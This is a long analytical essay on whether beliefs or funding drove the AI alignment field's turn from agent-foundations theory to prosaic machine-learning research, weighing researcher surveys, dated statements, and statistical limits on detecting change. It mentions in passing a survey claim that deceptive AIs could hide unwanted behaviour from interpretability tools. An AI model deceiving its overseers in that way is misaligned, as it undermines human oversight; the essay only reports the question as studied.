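# Did beliefs or money move first? Measuring the timing of the alignment field's turn to prosaic research

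## The question, and what each explanation predicts

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers or users intend. Researchers in the field worry mostly about systems more capable than any in use today, because a very capable system pursuing other goals could do great harm. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) gave an early definition in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, where they call a smarter-than-human system aligned if it reliably pursues beneficial goals.

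Over the past decade, and faster since late 2022, most alignment research has moved from theory about agents in general to experiments on the kind of machine-learning systems that companies already build. Funding and jobs have moved the same way. People in the field disagree about whether beliefs or money moved first. Some hold that researchers saw what language models could do and changed their minds, and that funding followed. Others hold that funders and AI companies paid for one kind of work and that researchers' beliefs followed the money. The part of this disagreement that concerns timing could in principle be settled by comparing a dated record of researchers' stated views (a belief series) with dated records of funding and employment (a money series and a jobs series) to see when each one turned. Nobody appears to have published that comparison for alignment, so any answer has to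 be pieced together from records made for other purposes.

### Prosaic alignment and agent foundations

Prosaic alignment is research on aligning advanced AI that assumes developers will build it with techniques much like today's machine learning. The name comes from Paul Christiano, who proposed it in 2016 and later ran OpenAI's language-model alignment team (Filan, 2021). He had in mind an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can match people across most intellectual work, built without any fundamentally new ideas about how intelligence works. He argued that researchers could already sketch code that might become such a system, given enough computing power, but not code that would make it act on anyone's actual wishes. Waiting would not close the gap, because by assumption no great insight would arrive.

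A typical prosaic task is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Researchers show people pairs of answers from a language model and ask which is better. They train a second model to predict those choices, then train the language model to give answers that the second model scores highly. OpenAI used this method to train InstructGPT, and later used InstructGPT's techniques in ChatGPT. In *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (2026), Richard Ngo, who worked on alignment at DeepMind before joining OpenAI, cites OpenAI's finding that its labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times larger.

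Agent foundations is theoretical research on agency, decision and goals that does not depend on any current type of AI system. One problem it studies is naturalized induction. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described an idealised predictor that receives one bit at a time from its environment and must guess the next. It considers every environment that a computer could simulate, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and is scored on how well it predicts. Soares and Fallenstein point out that this predictor is outside the world it predicts, whereas a real AI runs on hardware inside that world. The hypotheses then have to be limited to worlds that contain the predictor, and nobody knows what that set is, what "simpler" means within it, or how to score the result. Work on this problem produces definitions and proofs and needs no trained model. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the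 nonprofit behind the agenda, says in its research guide that its work looks much more like pure mathematics than practical machine learning.

Organisations do not fit neatly into the two camps. MIRI adopted the title "Agent Foundations" only in July 2016, to help distinguish that agenda from another one. In the same year it took up a second agenda, on machine learning, in which Taylor and colleagues (2016) asked for methods that would still work on machine-learning systems much more capable than existing ones. A grant to MIRI in 2016 is therefore weak evidence of which approach the funder preferred. Topics are also hard to classify. In the comments under an earlier essay in his series, *What just happened?* (the retrospective of AI alignment), Ngo and another researcher discuss several mathematical lines of work, including game theory for many agents and causal models of what an agent is.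 The other researcher presents them as progress in technical AI safety generally. Ngo answers that nobody promoted them as prosaic alignment and that at least those two belong to agent foundations. Anyone who counts papers by topic has to decide how to classify such cases, and the decision can change the trend.

The work appears mainly in two places. The Alignment Forum, which opened in 2018, is a curated website where researchers post essays and informal results. arXiv is a free server where scientists in many fields post papers, often before peer review. Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding AI alignment research*, collected 2,138 pieces from the Forum and 707 alignment papers from arXiv, and found that theory tends to appear on the Forum and applied work on arXiv. Counting only arXiv papers would make the field look more prosaic than it was, and counting only Forum posts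 would make it look less prosaic.

### After ChatGPT, and who pays

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Ngo describes the launch as one of the most accelerating events in the history of AI and says it drew many billions of dollars into the field. It also left companies with a mass-market product whose behaviour they had to control. *Nobody’s on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023) describes all the laboratories as using human-feedback training and its variants to align their current models. Later that year, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* (2023) judged that the big laboratories were relying almost entirely on scalable oversight, methods for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check unaided. In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment in which AI agents researched ways to reduce ten kinds of alignment failure, including deception, in existing models.

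The turn may have started before ChatGPT, however. Ngo dates a "partial paradigm shift" towards empirical work to around the mid-2010s, when OpenAI was founded and Open Philanthropy became active in the field. If he is right, a comparison that begins in 2022 would capture only a later acceleration.

Philanthropists, AI companies and governments pay for alignment research. The largest philanthropic funder, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025), makes grants to nonprofits, universities and individuals. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic employ alignment researchers and supply the computing power needed for experiments on large models. Governments pay through bodies such as the United Kingdom's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Grant dates and amounts are usually public, but companies' spending on salaries usually is not, so grant totals alone cannot show how funding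 changed over time.

### Four explanations

The simplest explanation is that evidence changed researchers' minds and funding followed. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) describes such evidence. In the 2010s the leading systems learned by trial and error in simulated environments, as AlphaGo Zero did through millions of games against itself, and it was unclear how anyone would teach such a system human values. Language models first learn from vast amounts of human writing and pick up a working grasp of those values in the process. Developers also release models in small steps, which gives researchers the chance to fail and try again. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) reports that its author's estimate of the danger fell over half a decade, primarily because of the properties of language models. If this explanation holds generally, researchers who doubted the prosaic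 approach should be on record changing their views before grants and job openings shifted toward it. Personal testimony can confirm that someone's view changed, but it is much weaker evidence of when, because people remember what persuaded them better than they remember the date.

The opposite explanation puts money and jobs first. Ngo argues that it is easy to make a case for almost any line of research by reasoning about its distant effects, so incentives end up determining which arguments prevail. He writes that the pull of money, prestige and closeness to power was a large part of why he joined OpenAI. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who favours theory, imagines the head of an AI company consulting two safety thinkers. One thinks alignment is very hard and incompatible with a race to AGI. The other's view leaves some room for racing, and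 it becomes the company's official position. In the comments on Ngo's retrospective, one person attributed the field's shape partly to how Open Philanthropy allocated money. Another replied that the clash between the funder's agenda and that of the field's founders was a bigger problem than the existence of one dominant funder. If this explanation is right, funding and hiring should change first, then papers on the funded topics, and finally stated beliefs, with the largest changes in belief among people who took the jobs.

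A common cause could also have moved both beliefs and money. ChatGPT, or the run of language models that led up to it, may have separately changed researchers' beliefs and increased funding. Both series should then turn soon after the event and close together. Which one leads would depend mostly on how fast each can change. A researcher can post a new opinion overnight, while a foundation needs months to make a grant and a company needs months to hire. A short lead for beliefs would therefore fit this explanation about as well as it fits the evidence-first one. However, Ngo traces ChatGPT to WebGPT, a web-browsing model that several alignment-minded researchers at OpenAI helped to build, and to the human-feedback work on InstructGPT. Christiano has disputed that human feedback mattered much to ChatGPT's effect. To the extent that Ngo is right, ChatGPT was partly a product of the field's earlier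 turn, so it was not entirely an outside cause.

Finally, the field's average belief may have shifted through turnover, without any individual changing their mind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 researchers give the prosaic approach an average credence (the probability a person assigns to a claim) of 30 percent, and that 200 newcomers arrive with an average of 70 percent. The field's average rises to about 57 percent, although nobody has reconsidered anything. The *Shallow review* noted "whole new types of people" contributing in 2023. Departures can also shift the average, as Wentworth shows with two imaginary beginners. Alice takes on a hard theoretical problem, sees correctly that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for policy work. Bob picks an easier problem, gets results within a few months, and keeps his funding. Repeated across a field, this leaves mostly people like Bob,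 and Wentworth grants that it would do so whether or not Bob's problem is the right one. A later reviewer of the essay objected that much of what Wentworth criticises is correct prioritisation by tractability, in which case Bob stays because the evidence favours his choice.

Turnover is hard to detect in averages. Newcomers need salaries, so funding and jobs shift toward prosaic research before the average belief does, just as they would if money had changed people's minds. Distinguishing the two explanations requires following the same researchers over several years, so the table has a separate column for this.

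| Explanation | Predicted order | Views of the same researchers over time |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence first | Evidence, then beliefs, then money and jobs | Change before the money moves |
| Money first | Money and jobs, then papers, then beliefs | Change after the money moves |
| Common cause | One event, then beliefs and money close together, in either order | Change soon after the event |
| Turnover | Money and jobs, then the field's average belief | Stay roughly the same |

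In the table, "beliefs" means researchers' beliefs. Funders have beliefs too, and a funder who read the evidence early would move money before most researchers had stated their views. This is one reason why an explanation can predict the right order and still be wrong.

### Three beliefs under one name

"Belief in prosaic alignment" can mean at least three things. The first is a forecast that advanced AI will come from present methods. The second is a claim of feasibility, that people can align such AI. The third is a claim of priority, that research on aligning it is the best use of effort now. Nanda's guide for newcomers, *An Introduction to the AI Alignment Landscape*, lists the first two separately, as "Prosaic AI Alignment" and "How hard is alignment?"

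Christiano's position in 2016 shows how loosely a forecast of prosaic AGI can be connected to a research priority. He put the chance of prosaic AGI at no more than "reasonable", by which he meant above 10 percent, and he thought nobody could be confident either way about whether it could be aligned. A survey that asked only for his forecast would have recorded him as close to a sceptic. He still argued that prosaic AGI should be the largest focus of alignment research, because work could start at once and whatever AGI developers did build would probably share some techniques with the prosaic kind. Research would also matter most if AGI came soon, and an early AGI was more likely to be prosaic. Even strong evidence that the problem was insoluble would be useful, he argued, since it might persuade developers to coordinate on another route.

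Ngo has ended up with nearly the reverse combination. He thinks AGI is now much closer and that nobody has learned anything fundamentally new about intelligence in getting there, so he considers the forecast of prosaic AGI vindicated. Yet the research that excites him is agent foundations, which he wants to use to align neural networks that other people will build in the prosaic way. He argues in his retrospective that the forecast's success lends little support to the research programme built on it.

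Confidence that alignment is feasible can even lower its priority. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, formerly of the nonprofits FAR.AI and Redwood Research, told Transformer that he left his safety job in December 2025 because he expects current strategies to be enough and saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, is more guarded about feasibility but works on the same class of systems. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he writes that many current approaches will not work the same way once people can no longer understand what models do, and that his team made little progress in 2025 on tasks where good work is hard to define and check. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* goes further, arguing that little evidence so far rules out a difficulty on the scale of the Apollo programme.

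The three beliefs also change for different reasons. An impressive new language model is direct evidence about the forecast, but it is evidence about feasibility only to the extent that its good behaviour carries over to much stronger systems. Priority depends on the other two beliefs and on how many people already work on the problem, so new funding could lower it among researchers who were becoming more confident in prosaic methods. The forecast might have changed before funding rose, and the sense of priority afterwards. A belief series that mixed answers to the three questions could show a turning point that matches none of the three beliefs.

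## Surveys of what alignment researchers believe

Repeated surveys would probably be the most direct way to track alignment researchers' beliefs, since each records many people's answers to the same questions at a known date. At least five surveys since 2021 have included people who work on alignment or on AI risk more broadly, but none appears to repeat another's questions. Researchers compared agendas (research programmes with their own methods, such as interpretability) in two of them, both conducted after ChatGPT's release, when the turn to prosaic work was well under way. Other surveys used the same questions before and after the release, but they sampled machine-learning researchers in general rather than the alignment field.

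### Ratings of research agendas

The broadest set of ratings comes from AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*. AE Studio, a company that does some alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers in early 2024. It recruited nearly all of them through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two discussion sites popular in the field, and donated $40 to charity for each eligible respondent. Respondents rated research directions, grouped much as in the 2023 *Shallow review*, on a five-point scale from "very unpromising" to "very promising". Evaluations, which test what models can do and how they behave, and interpretability, which studies the computations inside them, were rated highest. Other prosaic approaches, such as fine-tuning models or eliminating deception, came next, followed by having AI systems solve alignment. Theory was rated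 lowest.

AE Studio restricted eligibility to alignment researchers with current grant funding, and later said that about 80 percent of the sample had some kind of funding. Researchers whose agendas had lost funding were therefore less likely to appear. If funders had moved money from theory to evaluations in 2023, that could have raised the ratings for evaluations in 2024 even if nobody had changed their mind. Only about 40 percent of respondents had been in the field for two years or more, so most had no views as alignment researchers from before 2022 that could have changed.

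One person who abandoned the questionnaire halfway guessed in the comments that those who finished it were more junior and less involved than the phrase "alignment researcher" suggests. AE Studio replied that about 75 percent of respondents had done alignment work for more than a year, and that people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research had taken part. The ranking has some support from a commenter at MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced alignment researchers, who reported similar priorities among its summer 2024 applicants and prospective mentors. The result was also inconvenient for AE Studio, which wants more work on neglected approaches and expects its own to fall into the unpopular theory group. The company suspects that researchers like evaluations and interpretability because progress there is tangible and prestigious, but the ratings cannot test this.

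A year later, *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked about much finer divisions of the field. O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers, starting with those whose papers exemplified each area, and 53 replied between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents rated the areas they knew from a list of 105 in technical research on AI reliability and security. For importance, they said how far they agreed that solving an area's core problems "would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm" from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. For tractability, they said how far they agreed that about $10 million more over two years "would lead to significant, measurable advancements". O'Brien and colleagues averaged each set of answers on a scale from 1 to 5 and multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score out of 25.

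Research on how abilities emerge as models grow received the top score, 21.25. Three respondents rated its importance, all giving it a 5, and four rated its tractability, averaging 4.25. If one of the three importance raters had chosen "neutral" instead of "strongly agree", the score would have fallen to about 18.4 and the area would have dropped out of the top five. The fourth-placed area, monitoring of AI agents built on language models, had nine raters, so its position is somewhat more secure. The respondents had probably chosen to work in the areas they rated, which may help explain why 52 of the 53 found at least one area both important and tractable. O'Brien and colleagues describe the results as directional.

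Both surveys found that respondents favored practical evaluation over theory, which is reasonable evidence of what funded and published researchers preferred in 2024 and early 2025. Their results on interpretability are harder to reconcile. AE Studio's respondents placed it near the top, whereas O'Brien and colleagues listed two kinds of research into models' inner workings, mechanistic reasoning and eliciting latent knowledge, among eight areas that were highly important but not tractable with $10 million over two years. Respondents could consistently hold both views, since a line of research can be promising and still need more money or time than that. A reader who treated the two surveys as a trend might wrongly conclude that researchers lost confidence in interpretability between 2024 and 2025.

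### Questions about risk and current methods

The only one of the five surveys that predates ChatGPT did not ask about research agendas. In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. He contacted MIRI's research team and recent leavers from OpenAI directly, and asked representatives at OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and two academic centres to pass the survey on. He asked how likely it was that the value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been" because of "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research", and how likely this was to result from AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* reports median answers of 20 and 30 percent. A high answer to the first question implies that safety research matters a great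 deal, but a respondent could give one whether they favoured agent foundations or human-feedback training.

In 2017, after talking to another researcher, Bensinger predicted that at least 80 percent of the safety researchers at five leading organisations would put more than 10 percent on a claim close to his first question. In 2021 the figure among respondents from those organisations was 58 percent (11 of 19). He thought the gap partly reflected shifts in the field since 2017, but also that it cast doubt on his original prediction. The 2017 figure was a guess about other people's beliefs, so the gap cannot show how far those beliefs moved.

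The survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) included the statement "Existing ML paradigms can produce AGI", which is almost the same as the forecast that advanced AI will come from present methods. It defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and 111 replied. Only 27 percent agreed with the statement. On a scale from 1 to 5, safety researchers averaged 3.57, academics 2.40 and people in industry 2.29.

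That difference fits the idea that people in the alignment field have become unusually confident in the prosaic forecast, but it comes from very few people. Safety researchers made up 9 percent of the sample, and most of them came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge. All nine averages Field reports for them match a whole number divided by 7 to two decimal places (3.57 is 25/7), which suggests that only seven of them answered these questions. The survey also covers only one date, so the seven may have held this view for years, or may have entered the field because they held it.

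In 2026 CaML (Compassion Aligned Machine Learning), an organisation that tries to build compassion for all sentient beings into AI systems, polled people on disputed questions in alignment. A panel of 14 people answered 14 of the questions privately, and users of the Effective Altruism Forum cast 1,444 votes on 15, or about 96 per question. Both groups used an 11-point scale from −5 (strong disagreement) to +5 (strong agreement). The statement "Deceptive AIs will be able to hide unwanted behaviours from mechanistic interpretability tools" bears directly on a prosaic agenda. Among Forum voters, 84 percent agreed with it, while the panel was close to evenly split, with an average of +0.4.

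Neither group represents alignment researchers well. Anyone on the Forum could vote, and a commenter pointed out that about five of the 14 panellists work mainly on animal welfare or digital sentience. CaML accepted the criticism and described the polls as a first probe meant to start discussion. The polls also do not yet form a series. An earlier round in June 2026, *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies*, included statements that the later round did not repeat, such as one on whether research into the suffering of digital minds is tractable enough to work on.

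### Why the results do not form a series

Each survey reached different people in a different way, so a difference between two surveys' results could come entirely from who answered. Wording can also have a large effect. One of Bensinger's respondents gave 15 percent for his first question and 30 percent for his second, then explained that the first answer would also have been 30 percent if "technical AI safety research" included work done while building AGI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a report on a large survey of machine-learning researchers, cites a more extreme case in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how researchers asked for them.

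The scales cannot be converted into one another. A researcher might call an agenda very promising while giving it a 10 percent chance of working, much as Christiano gave prosaic AGI priority without being confident that it would come. In the comments under *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, a critic with access to larger surveys of effective altruists noted that "promising" can also suggest an early venture that has yet to develop. If respondents read it that way, an agenda's rating could fall as it matured, even while confidence in it rose. O'Brien and colleagues asked about tractability in terms of additional money. As funding for an area grows, another $10 million may achieve less, and ratings could fall for that reason alone.

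CaML came closest to asking for credences on specific claims about methods, since it told voters to treat their percentage of agreement as their credence. But its headline figure is the share of voters on the agreeing side of neutral. If 84 percent of voters agreed with a claim, the figure would be the same whether they thought it slightly more likely than not or were nearly certain of it.

Suppose someone avoided all of these problems by repeating AE Studio's survey word for word with 125 new respondents, and about half of the field held some view. With random sampling, the standard error of each survey's estimate would be √(0.5 × 0.5 / 125), or about 4.5 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two independent samples is √2 times as large, about 6.3 points. By the usual convention, a difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors, or about 12 points here, to count as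 more than sampling noise, so a rise from 50 to 60 percent would not qualify. Even if the true change were 12 points, comparing the two surveys would reveal it only about half the time, and the change would have to be about 18 points for an 80 percent chance of detection. Each survey would need about 770 respondents to distinguish a 5-point change from noise. For Bensinger's 19 researchers, the margin on a single share is roughly 22 points, so the 80 percent he had predicted is at the very edge of the range consistent with his sample.

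These margins assume random samples, and none of the surveys had a random sample in which everybody replied. Self-selection can produce a change of any size in the results. In a hypothetical field that is evenly divided over interpretability in both years, a fifth of each side replies to the first survey, so 50 percent of respondents are in favour. The organisers advertise the second survey on a website that supporters of interpretability read, and 30 percent of supporters reply but still only 20 percent of the rest. Now 60 percent of respondents are in favour, although nobody has changed their mind. More respondents would narrow the sampling margin but would not remove this error.

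### Questions asked more than once

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has asked machine-learning researchers several questions in the same words since 2016. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) drew 738 responses, from 17 percent of the authors it contacted at NeurIPS and ICML, two large machine-learning conferences. The survey closed in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's release. A 2023 round had a 15 percent response rate. In each round, respondents said how much society should prioritise AI safety research "relative to how much it is currently prioritized". They also read computer scientist Stuart Russell's summary of the alignment problem (a system pursuing a badly specified goal may sacrifice everything the goal leaves out) and judged how important and how hard the problem was. In the table, most figures are sums of published answer categories,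 and a dash marks a figure missing from the published results used here.

| Machine-learning researchers' answers | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society should prioritise safety research "more" or "much more" | 49% | 69% | 70% |
| Russell's problem is at least moderately important | about two thirds | 82% | – |
| It is at least as valuable to work on now as other AI problems | about a third | 60% | – |
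| It is very important or among the most important in the field | – | 58% | 54% |
| It is harder or much harder than other AI problems | – | 57% | 57% |

Most of the measured rise in concern came before ChatGPT. The 20-point increase between 2016 and 2022 is too large to be sampling noise (even with only 100 respondents in each year, the margin of error would be about 14 points), while the changes from 2022 to 2023 are small. Like Ngo's dating of the turn to the mid-2010s, this is a reason not to start a belief series in November 2022. We can learn little more about timing from the surveys, because the six-year gap could hide a sudden change in any one year, and philanthropic money for AI safety was growing over the same period. The priority question also measures views relative to current effort, so if society was doing more safety work by 2023, the same 70 percent could reflect a desire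 for a higher absolute level than before.

Other beliefs moved sharply while these stood still. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that respondents' expected date for human-level performance moved 13 to 48 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, depending on the phrasing. A researcher would therefore find a turning point around ChatGPT using AGI forecasts as the belief series, but hardly any using views on the priority of safety research. Neither question distinguishes prosaic alignment from agent foundations. AI Impacts' examples of safety research ranged from interpretability to formal verification and policy.

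*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports the answers of 296 researchers from the same two conferences, collected in 2019, between the first two rounds, but with many questions reworded. Their median probability of an extremely bad outcome from advanced AI was 2 percent, compared with the 5 percent AI Impacts found in both 2016 and 2022. The three figures show a dip and a recovery, but AI Impacts warns that the rewording makes much of the 2019 data not directly comparable, and the dip may come from the wording.

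The question *Will the first AGI be based on deep learning?*, which Barnett opened on the forecasting website Metaculus in 2020, comes close to the prosaic forecast. Deep learning is the use of many-layered neural networks, and today's language models rely on it. In late 2024 the median of 267 forecasters was 95 percent and the mean about 85 percent. Because the wording stays fixed and people can revise their forecasts at any time, the question's history could show whether confidence rose before or after November 2022. The 95 percent figure alone isn't evidence of a rise, since forecasters may have been nearly as confident when the question opened. Anyone can take part, so even a complete history would describe Metaculus users rather than alignment researchers. The question is also broader than the prosaic forecast, because a system could use deep learning and still depend on new ideas as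 important as any in today's models.

### Views and guesses about other people's views

AE Studio asked respondents for most opinions twice, first as "I think X" and later as "I think the community believes X", so it could compare the average view with the average guess. Alignment researchers accurately guessed how the community ranked research agendas, but they misjudged its views on other matters. Most did not expect AGI within five years but thought their colleagues did. They also thought their colleagues saw capabilities and alignment work as incompatible, but most colleagues did not.

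Answers about feasibility depended heavily on the question, so the same survey could be cited as evidence of pessimism or optimism. Respondents generally did not think that current research was on track to solve alignment before AGI arrives. When asked whether the field would make significant progress by then, however, they were more optimistic than they expected one another to be.

AE Studio also surveyed about 250 effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and asked them to rate causes such as global health, animal welfare and AI risk. On the five-point scale, they gave AI risk an average of 3.84 but guessed that the community would give it 4.43. They rated global health and animal welfare above AI risk, but expected the community to put AI risk and other existential risks on top. AE Studio observed that the causes with the most funding matched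 these guesses better than the respondents' actual views. It suggested that large funders such as Open Philanthropy valued reducing existential risk more than the average member did, and that members had mistaken the funders' preference for the community's.

If the same thing happened in alignment, the field's apparent consensus could have followed money while private beliefs stayed the same. Remarks that "most researchers now think" something would then reflect a view that funders had helped to create, and an analyst who used them to date the field's change of mind would partly be dating the funding. Newcomers who deferred to the apparent consensus might then adopt it sincerely. People may also be less than candid about their own views. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Bensinger's post, *Existential risk from AI survey results*, recalled feeling uneasy about giving genuine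 probabilities in a 2020 survey of alignment and strategy researchers. The commenter had also noticed a personal tendency to give unusually low probabilities of transformative AI to listeners who might find high ones off-putting.

However, this gap may not have existed among effective altruists. The critic in the comments cited surveys by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, that included more than 500 employees of effective-altruist organisations and 800 people doing direct work. Both groups gave AI risk and biosecurity the highest priority. If those surveys are more accurate, AE Studio's respondents guessed the community's views correctly but held unusual views themselves. AE Studio defended its sample and said it had asked how promising each cause was, whereas Rethink Priorities had asked which causes should get priority for resources. In the replies under *Key takeaways from our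 EA and alignment research surveys*, it also said it would give Rethink Priorities' results more weight when deciding on specific actions. In any case, AE Studio's remark about funding was informal and did not compare the ratings with grant totals.

Alignment researchers showed no such gap over agendas. Their accurate guesses are equally consistent with funders having followed researchers' views and with researchers having adopted the funders' views by 2024. A gap that opened when funding shifted and closed as private beliefs changed to match would be good evidence for the money-first explanation, but detecting it would require asking the same pair of questions at several dates.

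### A panel that would measure change

AI Impacts has already used something close to the right design with machine-learning researchers. In 2022 it contacted everyone who had completed its 2016 or 2019 survey and asked them the same questions again, to compare the same people's answers over time. Its published summary of the 2022 survey gives results only for the main sample, not for this group.

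An alignment panel could recruit from a list instead of by open invitation, for example everyone who published alignment work or held an alignment job or grant in a given year. The organisers would survey the same people every six months, including those who had since left the field or lost their funding. They would add newcomers each year but report their answers separately, so that turnover was not mistaken for people changing their minds. When a question had to change, they could give the old and new versions to random halves of the panel. The 2023 survey of machine-learning researchers did this after adding an example to the definition of safety research, and found no significant difference between the versions across 1,329 answers.

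The survey would need separate questions for the forecast, the feasibility claim and the priority claim. For the forecast, respondents could give a probability that the first AGI will come from techniques much like today's machine learning. For feasibility, they could assume that it does and give a probability that people will be able to align it. For priority, they could divide 100 additional researchers among a fixed list of agendas, which would make them choose even if they found every agenda promising. After each question, they could also guess the panel's average answer, which would show whether perceived opinion moved before private opinion.

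Each wave would also record who paid the respondent, for which agenda, and since when. The organisers would ask for the dates of applications and offers too, including unsuccessful ones, because someone may adopt an employer's outlook while preparing to apply. People would be more candid about their funders if no funder could see individual answers.

Following the same people also makes smaller changes detectable. Suppose that 15 percent of 125 panel members come to favour an agenda between two waves and 5 percent turn against it, a net gain of 10 points. With two independent samples, that gain would be smaller than the 12-point margin of error. In a panel, only the people who switch add to the noise, and the margin falls to √((0.15 + 0.05 − 0.10²) / 125) × 1.96, or about 8 points. This calculation assumes that everybody answers both times. If people who lose faith in an agenda stop answering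 surveys about it, the panel would understate the turn against it, so the organisers would have to compare the earlier answers of people who stayed and people who dropped out.

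## Dated statements by researchers and organisations

Alignment researchers argued publicly, under their own names and on known dates, well before anyone surveyed them. Their essays, strategy reports and interviews can show what particular people thought in 2016 or 2020, which no new survey can recover. But the researchers chose when to write and what to write about, so anyone looking for a change of mind can usually find one. Agreeing on a procedure before reading the texts would reduce that risk.

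### From essays to a belief series

An analyst would use dated records to list a group of people, such as everyone who wrote an alignment paper or worked for an alignment organisation in 2018, before reading what they wrote. Starting from memorable essays would over-represent people who changed their minds, because a researcher who holds the same view for ten years has little reason to announce it. The list should also include people who published nothing about their views, so that the analyst knows how many are missing from the record.

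Two coders would then read every text separately and record the author's position on the forecast, the feasibility claim and the priority claim. They could enter +1 if the author thinks the claim is more likely true than not, −1 if less likely, and 0 if the author discusses it but remains undecided. If the text does not address the claim, they would leave the entry blank, because a zero would wrongly record the author as undecided. They would also note whose view it is, whether the author holds it now or is recalling it, and any conditions attached. For example, Transformer reports safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's view that existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7 percent, but only with political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety.

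Coders sometimes agree by luck, so raw agreement overstates how reliable they are. Cohen's kappa corrects for this: κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where p₀ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. In an invented example, two coders choose only between "endorses" and "rejects", each picks "endorses" for 70 percent of texts, and they agree on 80 percent. Chance would give 0.7² + 0.3² = 58 percent agreement, so κ is 0.22 / 0.42, or about 0.52. With coding of that quality, a turning point that depended on a handful of texts would be unreliable.

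In 2017 MIRI began looking for new foundations for AI that would not rely on gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that trains modern neural networks. In *2020 Updates and Strategy*, published on 21 December 2020, MIRI's executive director Nate Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed". The rest of the report suggests that MIRI, a theoretical organisation, was not moving towards prosaic alignment, but a hurried coder might record this statement as evidence that it was.

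| What the coder records | Entry | Basis in MIRI's 2020 report |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Blank | No estimate of whether AGI will come from present methods |
| Feasibility | −1 | Research leaders were "quite pessimistic" about most alignment proposals so far |
| Priority | −1 | MIRI's next directions were unlikely to resemble those popular elsewhere |
| Whose view | Soares and other research leaders | Some colleagues still hoped to rescue the project |
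| When it changed | December 2019 to December 2020 | A year earlier MIRI had still reported "steady progress" |

A second coder could defend a 0 for feasibility, because pessimism about existing proposals is weaker than a belief that no proposal can work.

A publication date is only the latest date by which the author had formed a view, so it is better evidence that a belief came before a job than that it came after. If a researcher publishes a view and later takes a job that fits it, the belief came first, unless they were already expecting the offer. If they publish after taking the job, the order is unknown, because they may have held the view before they applied. To show that the job came first, an analyst would need something the researcher wrote after starting work that still expressed the old view.

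### Christiano's argument and his jobs

Paul Christiano passes this test more clearly than most. He published his case for prosaic alignment on 19 November 2016. According to Filan, he went to OpenAI after completing his PhD in 2017. He had been thinking about the subject since at least 2015, when he wrote a discussion of techniques for aligning machine-learning systems that Taylor and colleagues cite.

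His reasons also predate modern language models, and in this account no particular model release changed his mind. He thought the previous 30 years had shown that learning algorithms with plenty of computing power and data can do surprisingly well without anyone understanding how to think. He guessed that someone in 1990 could easily have given a 10 to 20 percent chance of AGI arriving by the kind of route he now called prosaic.

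The Alignment Forum republished Christiano's essay in November 2018. A program that collected Forum posts by date would therefore date his argument two years late and wrongly place it after he joined OpenAI.

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano later gave reasons for expecting alignment to be manageable. One was that many algorithmic problems are either solvable within 100 years or provably impossible, which inclined him to think that safety problems were reasonably likely to be easy. He also expected AI resembling current systems to be less difficult to align than MIRI did. This comparison with MIRI does not establish that he had grown more confident since 2016, when he thought nobody could be sure either way, because he could already have been more optimistic than MIRI then.

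Christiano then moved against the field's general direction, leaving OpenAI's language-model team for the Alignment Research Center, which *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) dates to 2021 and classifies as theoretical. One of the Center's main research problems, eliciting latent knowledge, is how to get an AI system to report everything it knows when people cannot check its answers. This work concerns systems trained by machine learning, so he could pursue it without changing his view of what mattered. A data series based on jobs would nevertheless show him moving from prosaic work to theory.

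Christiano also had some influence over funding. In *AI alignment topics*, an undated description of alignment funding, Christiano warned applicants of "a bias towards topics that I consider important". Here a researcher's beliefs helped decide which work received funding, but the document cannot be placed in the sequence without a date.

### MIRI's loss of confidence

MIRI's reports cover a longer period and include several changes of direction. In *2018 Update Our New Research Directions* (2018), Soares explained the programme MIRI had begun in 2017. He wrote that even large improvements in the robustness of current systems would leave an AGI built on similar principles "too opaque to align in practice". MIRI wanted methods as broadly applicable as gradient descent but designed from the start to be transparent. It planned to test its ideas by building software, so it could employ engineers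 as well as the unusual mathematicians it had relied on before.

A colleague, Benya Fallenstein, had started the predecessor of this work about three years earlier. MIRI had told donors in past fundraisers that it would open new lines of research if it had enough money, and in 2018 it reported "significant financial success over the past year". The idea therefore came before the money, which then helped determine how far MIRI could pursue it.

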